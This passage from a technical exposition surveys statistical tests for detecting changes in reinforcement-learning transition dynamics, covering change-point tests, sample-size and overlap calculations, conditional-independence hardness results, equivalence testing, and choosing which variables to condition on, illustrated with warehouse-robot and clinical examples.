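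The researchers searched for changes in the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well the resulting policies would perform. The table shows how many more daily steps they estimated when a policy was trained only on data after the latest change instead of on all 22 weeks, with one value for γ = 0.9 and one for γ = 0.95.

| Specialty | Interns | Latest change found | Difference in daily steps |
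|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | About 6 weeks before the end of the 22 weeks | +129 and +168 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | About 5 weeks before the end | −42 and −112 |
| Family practice | 125 | None | 0 and 0 |

In paediatrics, the p-values fell and then rose as the researchers included earlier weeks. They took this as evidence of at least two changes, with the interns' behaviour after the second resembling their behaviour before the first. If so, discarding the older data would throw away useful information, which may explain the worse policy. All these differences are estimates from past data, since nobody tried the policies on new interns.

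A change in the optimal Q-function usually doesn't show whether the rewards or the transitions changed. But here this week's step count is both the reward and part of next week's state, so the expected reward can't change unless the transition law does. If the changes in emergency medicine and paediatrics are real and the model of the state is right, the transition law changed as well.

The study suited the test because the app's randomisation never depended on the interns' responses. Other health apps adapt to their users' responses. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use among young adults. Twice a day, the app uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to decide whether to send a message, and the algorithm updates its decision rules over time. If such updates pool data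 from several people, one person's responses affect the messages that others receive, so the trajectories of different people are no longer independent.

### Testing the transition and reward functions directly

In a 2022 version of their paper, Li and colleagues left a direct test of the transition and reward functions to future research. Two of them soon helped develop one in *A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Shi and Wu, 2023). It tests whether both functions are constant and estimates when they changed. The hypothesis that both are constant is closer to the invariance hypothesis, and it would be false in every row of the table of robot changes except the first. Because it also includes the reward, a rejection alone doesn't establish that the transition law has changed.

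Their statistic is doubly robust, which generally means that errors in one fitted model do less harm if another is accurate, as in Chen and Lei's correction. This helps when the reference law is an estimate. Wang and colleagues report that their test controls false rejections and has high power, especially when the state has many coordinates, the case Li and colleagues wanted to avoid. They too illustrate their method with data from a mobile health study.

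### One long series that keeps changing

A single robot produces one long trajectory, and its surroundings may drift throughout. Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas (2025), in *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing*, extend the generalised covariance measure to such data. Their test asks whether two variables X and Y are independent at every time, given a third set of variables Z. It has four steps:

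1. Compute the product of the two residuals at each time, as in the original measure, but let both regressions on Z vary over time.
2. Add up the products from the start to each time s, divide by √T, where T is the number of time points, and take the largest absolute value over all s.
3. Estimate how much the products vary around each time, using a window of recent values that also captures their dependence.
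4. Simulate normal variables with these variances, recompute the statistic each time, and reject if the real one exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

Partial sums let the test detect a relationship that reverses. Suppose the products have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0.2 for 500 steps and then −0.2 for another 500. The total is about zero, so the original measure would probably miss the relationship. But the partial sum after 500 steps is about 100, which gives 100/√1000 ≈ 3.2, above the cutoff of about 2.24 for independent products.

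Like the original, the test tolerates small errors in both regressions but can miss a relationship that affects only the amount of noise. It allows the noise to depend on Z and on its own past, which many other residual-based tests don't. The theory requires the influence of past events to fade. A policy that permanently avoids wet floor after one early slip could violate this.

Despite its name, the test can't check whether dynamics have stayed fixed between two periods. Suppose Y is the next state, Z is the state and action, and X is a regime label that switches from 0 to 1 on the day of an update. The label is constant at any one time, so a time-varying regression predicts it with no residual. The hypothesis also allows the relationship between Y and Z to drift, so a floor that slowly gets more slippery doesn't violate it.

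The test is more useful for a variable that varies within each period. An engineer could let X be the warehouse temperature and test whether it helps predict slips once the recorded state and action are known, even while the floor wears down.

### A separate detector for each state and action

If there are only a few states and actions, engineers can avoid regression by keeping a separate list of outcomes for each state-action pair. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses this approach in a program that restarts a learning algorithm whenever it detects a change in the environment. The program works on tasks with repeated episodes of fixed length.

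For each combination of state, action and step of the episode, DARLING keeps one list for each possible next state. When the agent takes that action in that state at that step, the program adds a 1 to the list for the next state that occurred and a 0 to the others. The average of each list estimates one transition probability. DARLING keeps similar lists of rewards.

If a new policy visits wet floor five times as often, the wet-floor lists grow five times as fast, but the probability of a 1 stays the same. A change in visit frequency alone therefore produces no change for the detector to detect, although it does affect how soon the detector can detect a real change in the dynamics.

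DARLING also separates detection from learning. It regularly inserts a probing episode in which the agent chooses every action at random, and only these episodes add to the lists. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that its learned policy no longer selects. Random actions may be acceptable in a simulation or a trial of phone messages, but they could be dangerous for a robot near people.

After each new entry, the detector considers every way of splitting the list into an earlier and a later part. It compares how well two separate probabilities fit the data with how well a single one does. In the experiments, it sounds the alarm when the gain in log-likelihood exceeds

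log(n^{3/2}/δ)

where n is the length of the list and δ, which sets the tolerance for false alarms, is 1 divided by the square root of the number of episodes. With 50,000 episodes, as in the experiments, a rise in the slip probability from 0.20 to 0.40 would typically trigger the alarm after about 310 wet steps on each side of the change.

If there are too many states to keep separate lists, Gerogiannis and colleagues describe each state and action by a few numerical features and assume that the transition law is linear in them. The detector tracks the average features of the next state after a small set of state-action pairs. Because these features are functions of the next state, their expected values after each pair depend on the transition law and not on how often the agent returns to that pair.

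The theory requires random actions to reach every state often enough and changes to be far enough apart that each can be detected. Gerogiannis and colleagues say that nearly all of their ten benchmark environments violate these conditions, but DARLING still earned more reward than its competitors in every environment with abrupt changes. These environments averaged up to 659 changes per run. One competitor, MASTER, tests for changes indirectly, by checking whether the learner does worse than its theoretical guarantee allows. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes to detect anything in their simplest settings.

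The rewards don't measure how well DARLING detects changes, and its probing schedule gives reason to doubt that it detects them well. With natural logarithms, 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, the published formula calls for a probing episode about every 3,700 episodes, at least until the first restart. That makes 14 in a run of 50,000. A list with 14 entries could barely trigger the alarm even if a transition went from impossible to certain exactly halfway through. In an environment of that size, most of DARLING's advantage would have to come from something other than detection, such as a better underlying learning algorithm. To test the transition law with these lists, an engineer would need to probe much more often or add the steps from ordinary operation.

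## How much data does it take to notice a change?

DARLING's lists would be too short to reveal any but the most extreme changes. A standard formula gives the number of outcomes an engineer would need to detect a smaller one. Suppose the probability of slipping on a fast wet step rises from p₀ = 0.20 to p₁ = 0.30, with average p̄ = 0.25. The number of such steps that each regime needs is

n = [z_α · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β · √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

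where z_α = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z_β = 0.84 for 80% power. The result is 294. If fast wet steps make up 2% of all steps, the engineer has to record about 14,700 steps in each regime to collect them.

An engineer who doesn't know where to look might test 50 state-action pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each pair gets a level of 0.1% and z_α rises to 3.29. Each pair then needs 639 visits per regime, or about 32,000 steps in total if it makes up 2% of them. Fifty tests therefore cost only a little over twice as much data as one. The size of the change matters far more:

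| New slip probability (old: 0.20) | Visits per regime, one test | All steps per regime | Visits per regime, 50 tests | All steps per regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 82 | 4,100 | 178 | 8,900 |
| 0.30 | 294 | 14,700 | 639 | 32,000 |
| 0.25 | 1,094 | 54,700 | 2,381 | 119,000 |

The formula assumes independent outcomes. Along a trajectory, the outcomes of the first 294 visits to a state-action pair are independent if the recorded state is complete, because each outcome then depends only on that state and action.

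### Overlap

The calculation also assumes that both regimes contain enough fast wet steps, but a new policy may avoid them. This is a problem of overlap, the extent to which the compared regimes visit the same states and actions. Suppose each regime contains 3,000 fast steps, and 300 of those under the old policy were on wet floor. The table shows how high the new slip probability must be for the standard test to detect the rise from 0.20 with 80% power.

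| Wet share of the new policy's fast steps | Fast wet steps, old and new | Smallest detectable new slip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 and 1,500 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 300 and 300 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 300 and 60 | 0.37 |
| 0.5% | 300 and 15 | about 0.52 |
| 0% | 300 and 0 | none |

The smaller of the two step counts largely determines how small a change the test can detect. Collecting five times as many new wet steps lowers the smallest detectable slip probability only from 0.30 to 0.28, because the old slip rate remains uncertain. The engineer can't reduce that uncertainty by running the old policy again, since the new run would take place on today's floor.

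The engineer can compare old and new steps only if they match in action as well as state. If the new policy always slows down on wet floor, its records may contain thousands of wet steps but none comparable to the old fast ones. The test covers less of the transition law the more the policy changes. A fitted model can extrapolate to the missing cases, but the result then depends on the form chosen for the model.

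Engineers can also create overlap deliberately by having the new policy take the old policy's action in a small random share of steps. However, collecting 294 fast wet steps would result in about 59 slips at the old rate, or about 88 if the floor has got worse.

### Changes in a small part of the data

The generalised covariance measure missed the worse wet floor because it averages over all steps, and this problem grows as the changed region gets rarer. Suppose again that 2% of steps are fast and wet, and that all other steps have a slip probability of 0.05. If the slip probability on the fast, wet steps rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the overall slip rate rises only from 0.053 to 0.055. Detecting that difference takes about 200,000 steps per regime, even if the policy stays the same. Testing only the fast, wet steps reduces the total to 14,700 steps per regime. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test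 also needs about 200,000, because it compares similar steps across regimes but then sums the differences.

Let w be the share of steps in the changed region and δ the size of the change there. A test of that region needs a total number of steps proportional to 1/(wδ²). A test of the overall average needs a number proportional to 1/(w²δ²), because the average changes by only wδ. If the region becomes half as common, the regional test needs twice as many steps and the overall test needs four times as many.

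Separate tests need more data than the overall test when a small change affects every pair. Suppose all 50 pairs are equally common and the slip probability rises from 0.20 to 0.22 in each. The overall test needs about 6,500 steps per regime for 80% power. Fifty separate tests with a Bonferroni correction need about 85,000 for the same chance that at least one rejects. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can run both procedures, each at half the usual significance level.

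### No valid test for every continuous law

With 50 state-action pairs, the tester can compare steps that have exactly the same state and action, but the tests for continuous states all assume that similar states behave similarly. Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that some such assumption is unavoidable.

Their theorem covers any test, at any sample size, of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. If the test rejects with probability at most α under every distribution where X and Y are conditionally independent, the same limit holds under every distribution where they are conditionally dependent. At the 5% level, such a test would detect even a drastic change no more than 5% of the time. The theorem also applies when one variable is a regime label, as it is here.

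To illustrate the proof, suppose the robot records its position along an aisle to many decimal places, and its slip probability rose from 0.20 to 0.30 everywhere after an update. In a second warehouse, the floor never changed, but the slip probability is 0.20 wherever the twelfth decimal of the position is even and 0.30 wherever it is odd. The old policy happens to visit only even positions and the new policy only odd ones. The transition law in the second warehouse is the same in both regimes, yet the two warehouses can produce records that agree to eleven decimal places. A test that usually rejects in the first warehouse will therefore usually reject in the second too, wrongly.

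A tester could inspect the twelfth decimal, but the pattern might be in a later one. Shah and Peters show that for any test with power against some change, they can hide one variable far enough along the digits of Z to produce too many false rejections. In the second warehouse, the regimes also share no exact position. So with continuous states, whether regimes overlap depends partly on how small a difference we assume can matter.

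A changed law can be undetectable even when no unchanged law is close to it. Shah and Peters give a conditionally dependent distribution whose total variation distance from every conditionally independent one on the same bounded range is at least 1/24, and no valid test has power against it. The tester doesn't know which digits carry the pattern, and a mixture of many such patterns can closely imitate a real change.

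Shah and Peters also demonstrated the problem with their own test, the generalised covariance measure. They drew Z from a standard normal distribution and set both X and Y equal to

f_a(Z) = exp(−Z²/2) · sin(aZ)

plus independent noise. X and Y are conditionally independent for every a, but a larger a makes the curve oscillate faster. For sample sizes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they found a value of a at which the test, using boosted regression trees, falsely rejected more often than the intended 5%. The regressions couldn't follow the oscillations, so both sets of residuals contained the same leftover wave. For a robot, this would correspond to narrow stripes of slippery floor that the new policy happens to visit more often. More data helps with any fixed pattern of stripes, but there is always a finer one.

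Two kinds of extra knowledge avoid the theorem without any assumption about smoothness. One is that Z takes only a few values, so the tester can run a separate test for each. The other is the exact distribution of X given Z. Suppose a coin toss before each action decides whether the old or the new policy acts. Given the state and action, the probability that the new policy was in charge is

π_new(a | s) / (π_old(a | s) + π_new(a | s))

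An engineer who knows both policies can redraw the labels from these probabilities many times and compare the real statistic with those computed from the redrawn labels. This is a valid test of whether the environment responds to which policy is running. The test can't detect a floor that gets worse over months, because both policies are used on the same floor over the same period.

### The price of a smooth law

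If neither applies, the tester must assume something about how quickly the law can vary. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, calculated how much such an assumption helps when Z is a single number between 0 and 1. One assumption they consider is that the distribution of each variable given z changes by at most L·|z − z′| between z and z′, for a fixed constant L.

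They measure the size of a change by the total variation distance between the true distribution and the nearest conditionally independent one. They then look for the smallest distance at which some test can keep the sum of its false rejection rate and its miss rate below a fixed limit, such as 1/3, even in the worst case. With n independent steps, the required distance shrinks at the following rates, where s measures how smooth the law is, roughly as a number of derivatives. The first row is the usual rate for comparing a fixed number of proportions.

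| Setting | Detectable distance shrinks like | Data needed to detect half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of states and outcomes | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Continuous Z, discrete X and Y | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as much |
| All continuous, s = 2 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| All continuous, s = 1 | n^(−2/7) | 11.3 times as much |

The second row applies to a regime label and a slip indicator. The continuous rates assume that X and Y are both continuous, so they don't directly cover a regime label paired with a continuous next state.

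Neykov and colleagues reach these rates by dividing the range of Z into bins, with more bins for larger samples. In each bin, they estimate the squared distance between the joint distribution of X and Y and the one X and Y would have if they were independent. They take a weighted sum of these estimates over the bins. Without smoothness, this fails as the pooled slip rate does, because a single bin can contain both wet and dry floor. Narrower bins reduce this error but contain fewer steps.

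These rates also describe an easy case, because real states usually have several coordinates. With ten bins per coordinate, a state with one coordinate needs ten bins and a state with six needs a million. Each variable the tester adds to the conditioning set leaves fewer samples per bin on average.

### Many states with few visits each

A test can still work when most bins contain only a few steps. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, studied k separate groups of independent samples, such as k state-action pairs, with a two-valued label and a two-valued outcome. To distinguish no change from a total variation distance of at least ε, with a probability of at least 2/3 of being right, the number of samples must be of the order of

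max( √k/ε², min( k^(7/8)/ε, k^(6/7)/ε^(8/7) ) )

No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When ε is small enough for the first term to dominate, doubling the number of groups requires only about 1.4 times as much data. Otherwise, the number of samples still grows more slowly than the number of groups.

The test uses the quantity (p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀)² in each group, where p₀₁, for example, is the probability of an old step with a slip. This quantity is zero exactly when the label and the outcome are independent. It involves products of four probabilities, so an unbiased estimate requires at least four samples from the group, and a state-action pair with three visits contributes nothing. If visits are random and each pair gets one on average, fewer than 2% of pairs will have four or more. Doubling the data raises this to about 14%, so a change in rare pairs can go from almost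 undetectable to noticeable fairly quickly as data accumulates.

The distance ε also gives little weight to rare states. If the slip probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30 in states that account for 2% of steps, and the data contain equal numbers of steps from both regimes, ε is at most 0.001. A guarantee for ε = 0.01 would not cover this change, although a slip in those states may matter just as much as one anywhere else.

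Checking whether two transition tables agree can take much less data than estimating them. For outcomes with many values, a formula from Canonne and colleagues implies that on the order of k^(4/3) samples are enough to compare two regimes with k state-action pairs and k possible next states when ε is fixed. For k = 1,000, that is a constant times 10,000, whereas the full transition table has a million entries.

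### How the rarest state sets the length of a trajectory

The same saving appears in tests that use one long trajectory. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, compare a trajectory with a known Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their test needs

(1/π*) · max( √k/ε², t_mix )

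steps. Here k is the number of states, π* is the long-run share of steps that the known chain spends in its rarest state, and t_mix is roughly the time it takes to forget where it started. Estimating the whole chain would require k in place of √k.

In this formula, ε is the largest difference in any single state's next-state distribution. A change in a rare state therefore counts as much as the same change in a common one, and the factor 1/π* accounts for the extra steps needed to observe rare states. With 100 states, ε = 0.1 and t_mix below 1,000, the formula gives 100,000 steps if the chain spends 1% of its time in the rarest state, and a million if it spends 0.1%. Wolfer and Kontorovich prove that, in the worst case, any test needs at least on the order of √k/(ε²π*) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

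An engineer can't apply their procedure unchanged when the policy changes. It first counts the visits to each state and rejects if any count differs from its expected value by more than half. A robot that moves from 10% to 50% wet steps would fail this check before the test looked at a single slip. The chain itself also mixes the policy with the transition law, since

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a

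Only the second stage carries over. It compares the states that follow each visit with the reference. The engineer would apply it to each state-action pair and treat too few visits as missing evidence rather than a reason to reject.

In *Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains*, Fried and Wolfer (2021) use a different measure of distance and need about 1/(ε⁴π*) steps for chains that look the same forwards and backwards in time. Their result also requires the two chains to spend nearly the same share of time in every state. For ε = 0.1, each share may differ by at most 5% of its reference value, and most policy changes would violate this condition.

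All these bounds assume that the trajectory eventually reaches the states that matter. *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) gives an example in which it never does. One chain moves at random around a square of four states or a triangle of three, with no link between the two shapes. The other chain is identical except that it can also cross the square diagonally. If the trajectory starts in the triangle, it stays there, and no amount of data will reveal the difference.

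### Changes that the deployed policy never reveals

A change can also be undetectable because the policy never uses the part of the system that changed. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant when the old and changed systems produce the same distribution of trajectories under the deployed policy. This happens whenever the policy never visits a state-action pair where the two transition laws differ.

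In their example, a fault weakens an actuator by multiplying the third component of the action by a factor g, so the actuator delivers g·a₃ instead of a₃. If the policy always sets a₃ = 0, the actuator delivers 0 for every g, and any statistic computed from the records has the same distribution with or without the fault. A test at the 5% level then rejects at most 5% of the time, even with a billion steps of data.

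The fault starts to matter if a later policy uses that actuator. But if the old policy never used it, the engineer has no old steps to compare with the new ones, and instead needs records from a still earlier policy, a trusted model of the healthy system, or deliberate tests made in advance.

Nguyen and Huynh use the last two approaches. Their method runs short diagnostic movements that each target one actuator, and compares the response with a model's predictions for a healthy actuator and a faulty one. They tested this method and seven other ways of choosing the movements on six simulated robots with dormant faults. The table shows how often three of these eight methods detected the fault.

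| Simulated robot | Random choice | Choice by expected reduction in risk | Nguyen and Huynh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5% | 29.5% | 55.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5% | 33% | 75% |
| Hopper | 88% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Humanoid | 3.5% | 24% | 16.5% |
| Swimmer | 99% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Walker2d | 30.5% | 77% | 73.5% |

Probing makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. On the humanoid, none of the eight methods exceeded 24%. In another experiment, Nguyen and Huynh's method detected about 20% of faults with two diagnostic movements and 48% with four. These rates count only trials with a fault, so judging a method also requires its false alarm rate. Nguyen and Huynh's method also assumes that at most one actuator has changed.

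### Testing for a change below a tolerance

A dormant fault is an extreme case of the low power Lindé found in his simulated economies. The lower a test's power, the less a failure to reject should change an engineer's beliefs. Suppose the engineer thinks a change is as likely as not and runs a test at the 5% level. If the test's power is 80%, a failure to reject raises the probability of no change from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%. If its power is 20%, it rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

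An engineer who wants evidence that the dynamics have stayed nearly fixed can reverse the hypotheses. The first step is to choose a tolerance Δ, the smallest change that would matter, before looking at the data. The null hypothesis is then that the slip probability has changed by at least Δ, and rejecting it supports the claim that any change is smaller. A common procedure, called two one-sided tests, works as follows:

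1. Test whether the change is above −Δ, at the 5% level.
2. Test whether the change is below Δ, at the 5% level.
3. Conclude that the change lies within the tolerance only if both tests reject their null hypotheses.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The table shows this check for the robot, using Δ = 0.10.

| Slips on fast wet steps, old and new | p-value of the invariance hypothesis | 90% interval for the change | Within the tolerance? |
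|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 and 25 of 100 | 0.40 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Not established |
| 200 of 1,000 and 250 of 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes |

With 100 steps, the ordinary test detects no change, but the data are compatible with a rise of 0.15. With 1,000 steps, the test rejects invariance, but the engineer can still conclude that the change is too small to matter. This second result will be common in large deployments, since no real floor stays exactly the same.

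If the slip probability is 0.20 and hasn't changed, the engineer needs about 275 fast wet steps per regime for an 80% chance of showing that any change is smaller than a tolerance of 0.10. A tolerance of 0.05 takes about 1,100 steps. The engineer also needs more steps when the true change is close to the tolerance. If the probability has risen to 0.25, showing that the rise is smaller than 0.10 takes about 860.

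To claim that all 50 state-action pairs are within the tolerance, the engineer has to show it for each one. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because the engineer can make a false overall claim only if a pair whose change exceeds the tolerance passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But every pair has to pass, so each test needs a power of about 99.6% for an 80% chance of overall success. If every pair's slip probability stays at 0.20, that takes about 645 visits per pair in each regime.

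The Markov chain tests provide part of such a guarantee. If the trajectory is long enough and the test accepts, the engineer can conclude, at the stated error rate, that the difference is at most ε. However, the guarantee of acceptance applies only if the chain exactly matches the reference. If there is a harmless difference, the test may still reject, and more data can make rejection more likely.

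With continuous states, setting a tolerance for every state runs into Shah and Peters's difficulty again, because a narrow stripe of floor could have changed without any recorded step touching it. The engineer can either assume a smooth law or set the tolerance for the average slip probability in each of a few fixed zones. If the engineer uses zones, the data for each zone must have the same mix of positions in both regimes, by weighting if necessary. Otherwise, a new route through the zone will look like a change in the floor. A zone can't pass without data from both regimes, so missing data leaves the claim unproven.

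## Which variables should be conditioned on?

Every test described so far compares steps with the same state and action, so its result depends on what the tester counts as the state and which version of the action the log contains. A bad choice can cause a false rejection or hide a real change, and more data won't correct the error. The basic rule is to condition on the direct causes of the next state, including the action as the system executed it, and on nothing that happens after the step.

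The rule works because, given its direct causes, the next state is independent of everything it doesn't influence.

Suppose the tester conditions on some variables x and the action a, but leaves out a direct cause u. The test then compares

P_E(s′ | x, a) = Σ P(s′ | x, u, a) · P_E(u | x, a), summed over all values of u

Even when the transition law stays fixed, a new policy can change the distribution of an omitted variable given the variables the test conditions on. For example, a robot's position one second from now depends on its velocity. If the tester leaves velocity out and a new policy drives at 2 metres per second instead of 1, the robot will end up about a metre further on from the same position with the same steering command. The test will reject the hypothesis that the dynamics stayed fixed, although the robot's physics has not changed.

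Including a variable w from after the step causes a different error. By Bayes' rule,

P_E(s′ | s, a, w) = P(s′ | s, a) · P_E(w | s, a, s′) / P_E(w | s, a)

If w is the robot's next action, the fraction can change between regimes even when the transition law does not, because a new policy may react differently to a slip.

### Commanded and executed actions

Many systems have a controller that can override the policy. Suppose one sometimes slows the robot down after the policy has commanded it to go fast. On wet floor, the slip probability is 0.20 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. The controller used to override 10% of fast commands on wet floor, and after an update it overrides 50%. Among wet steps with a fast command, the slip rate falls from

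0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182

to

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

With 500 such steps in each regime, that is 91 slips against 55, and a test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.001, even though the floor hasn't changed. If the tester conditions on the executed speed instead, the difference disappears.

As noted earlier, a worn motor then no longer shows up as a change. Engineers who log both versions can avoid the choice. If the command affects the next state only through the executed action, then

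P(a_exec, s′ | s, a_cmd) = P(a_exec | s, a_cmd) · P(s′ | s, a_exec)

and they can test each factor separately. A change in the first factor points to the motor or the controller, and a change in the second to the floor.

### Discarding steps with an intervention

Dropping every step on which a safeguard intervened is harmless if the safeguard decides before the step, using only the recorded state, but not if it reacts to the outcome. Engineers may want to drop these steps because they don't show how the robot behaves on its own.

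Suppose a brake assistant intervenes when it senses a wheel beginning to slip. A wheel begins to slip on 20% of fast wet steps in both regimes. The old assistant intervenes before the robot slips in half of these cases, and the new one does so in 80%.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fast wet steps | 500 | 500 |
| Wheel begins to slip | 100 | 100 |
| Assistant intervenes | 50 | 80 |
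| Steps left after discarding | 450 | 420 |
| Slips among them | 50 (11.1%) | 20 (4.8%) |

On the remaining steps, the slip rate has more than halved (p ≈ 0.0006). The engineers should keep all 500 steps and use the start of a wheel slip as the outcome. Wheels begin to slip 100 times in each regime.

### When a risk score prompts treatment

Hospitals can't always go back to an earlier outcome in this way. Some use a program that predicts how likely a patient is to develop a complication without extra treatment. When the predicted risk is high, clinicians tend to treat the patient, and if the treatment prevents the complication, the prediction looks wrong.

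In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) ask when a hospital can monitor such a program using only untreated patients. These patients' outcomes are unaltered by treatment, but most of them have low predicted risks, and their mix changes as clinicians come to trust the program more or less. The program's overall error rate on them can therefore rise or fall for no medical reason. Feng and colleagues instead condition on the predicted risk and check whether patients with the same score still have the same outcomes. They show that this is valid if either of two conditions holds, given some assumptions about independence over time.

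One assumption is that clinicians' decisions depend only on the predicted risk and any other variables that the tester conditions on. Untreated patients are then representative of all patients with the same values of these variables.

The other condition allows clinicians to use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain score would develop the complication without treatment, but clinicians treat the sickest, so the rate among the untreated is only 20%. If the risk without treatment rises to 40% across all patients and the bias stays at 10 percentage points, the rate among the untreated rises to 30%, and the monitor detects the correct increase. This works for differences in risk but not in log-odds, because the log-odds rise by 0.44 for all patients and 0.54 for the untreated. If clinicians also get better at identifying the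 sickest, so that the bias grows to 20 points, the rate among the untreated stays at 20% and the monitor doesn't detect the change.

Hospitals may also retrain the program as new data come in. In that case, Feng and colleagues require different patients for retraining and monitoring. Otherwise, the outcomes under test would influence later predictions, and the tester would be conditioning on an effect of those outcomes.

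Their monitor adds up the differences between actual and expected outcomes from each possible date of change, and raises an alarm if the largest sum exceeds a threshold. The expected outcomes come from a model fitted only to earlier patients. The method sets the threshold from artificial outcomes, much as Hansen's bootstrap does. In simulations with a target of 10% false alarms, the false alarm rate exceeded 10% when the initial dataset was small and approached 10% as the dataset grew, even though treatment habits changed halfway through.

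Feng and colleagues also simulated three levels of trust in the program. At the lowest level, treatment did not depend on the predicted risk. At the middle level, the treatment rate equalled the predicted risk. At the highest, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone below it. When the true risk changed mainly for high-risk patients, more trust worsened the overlap problem by leaving few of those patients untreated, which greatly delayed the alarm. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference.

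In another simulation, clinicians began to rely on an unrecorded risk factor just as the true risks changed, which violates the condition of constant bias. The monitor's power fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the program's performance declined. But a single event, such as a new disease, could plausibly change both the risks and the clinicians' behavior at once.

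Feng and colleagues tried the monitor on a program that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. They trained the program on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with a target false alarm rate of 20%. The alarm came in late 2020, though judging by the chart, the change began that May. They name new medication practices, a different mix of surgical patients and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health as possible causes.

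The different mix of patients is on this list because the monitor conditions on the score and not on everything that causes nausea. Two groups with the same score can have different true risks, so a change in who has surgery can set off the alarm even if each kind of patient responds as before. A hospital would still want to know that its scores no longer match outcomes, but in a test of the transition law this alarm would be a false rejection caused by an omitted variable. The program also wasn't in use when these patients had their operations, so the study doesn't show how the monitor performs when the score itself prompts treatment.

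### A policy that depends on a confounded variable

The rule requires every direct cause to be recorded. If one is missing, a test that conditions on a smaller set of variables may still be valid, but its validity can depend on the policy that collected the data. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single decision. The system observes two variables, X1 and X2, picks an action A and receives an outcome R, which takes the place of the next state. An unrecorded variable U affects both X1 and R. In the medical version of the example, A is the dose of a drug, R is the patient's response, U is a genetic factor and the regimes are continents.

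The graph has these arrows:

- from the regime E to X1 and X2
- from U to X1 and R
- from X1 and X2 to A
- from X2 and A to R

No arrow runs from E to R, so R arises the same way in every regime. To find out whether a test will show this, the tester checks whether each path from E to R is open or blocked. Conditioning on a variable blocks the paths that run through it, unless the variable is a collider, where two arrows on the path meet. A collider blocks the path by default, and conditioning on it or on any of its effects opens the path. X1 is a collider between E and U, so knowing the value of X1 and how the regime affected it gives information about U.

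The table shows the four paths that matter. The longer paths all run through X2, which blocks them in every column.

| Path | Policy uses only X2; condition on X2 | Policy uses X1 and X2; condition on X2 | Policy uses X1 and X2; condition on X2 and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| E → X2 → R | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| E → X2 → A → R | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| E → X1 → A → R | doesn't exist | open | blocked |
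| E → X1 ← U → R | blocked | blocked | open |

If the policy uses only X2, every path from the regime to R is blocked, so the distribution of R given X2 is the same in all regimes. Saengkyongam and colleagues call such a set of variables invariant. If the policy also uses X1, the regime can affect R through X1 and the action, so the set {X2} appears non-invariant.

In data from this policy, no set of recorded variables is invariant. Conditioning on the action A blocks the path through A, but because A is an effect of the collider X1, it also opens the path from the regime through X1 and U to the outcome. Adding X1 to the conditioning set doesn't help, because conditioning on a collider directly also opens the path.

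A simplified numerical example shows the size of the effect. Let U be +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 equals U with probability 0.8 in the first regime and 0.2 in the second; otherwise it equals −U. Apart from X2's contribution, the outcome R is U after action 0 and −U after action 1. At some fixed value of X2, the policy picks action 0 with probability 0.9 if X1 is +1 and 0.1 if X1 is −1.

| Steps compared, all with the same X2 | Average outcome, first regime | Average outcome, second regime |
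|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| Steps with action 0 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| Steps with action 0 and X1 = +1 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| All steps, if a coin toss had picked the action | 0 | 0 |

In the first regime, action 0 mostly follows X1 = +1, which usually means U = +1. In the second regime, the same action usually means U = −1. A tester who compares steps with the same X2 and the same action is therefore comparing patients with different genes. If U were recorded, the tester could avoid this problem by conditioning on it.

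### Resampling the data to imitate another policy

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. Saengkyongam and colleagues resample the records so that they look as if a policy that ignores X1 had collected them, and then run the test. For a set S of variables, the procedure is:

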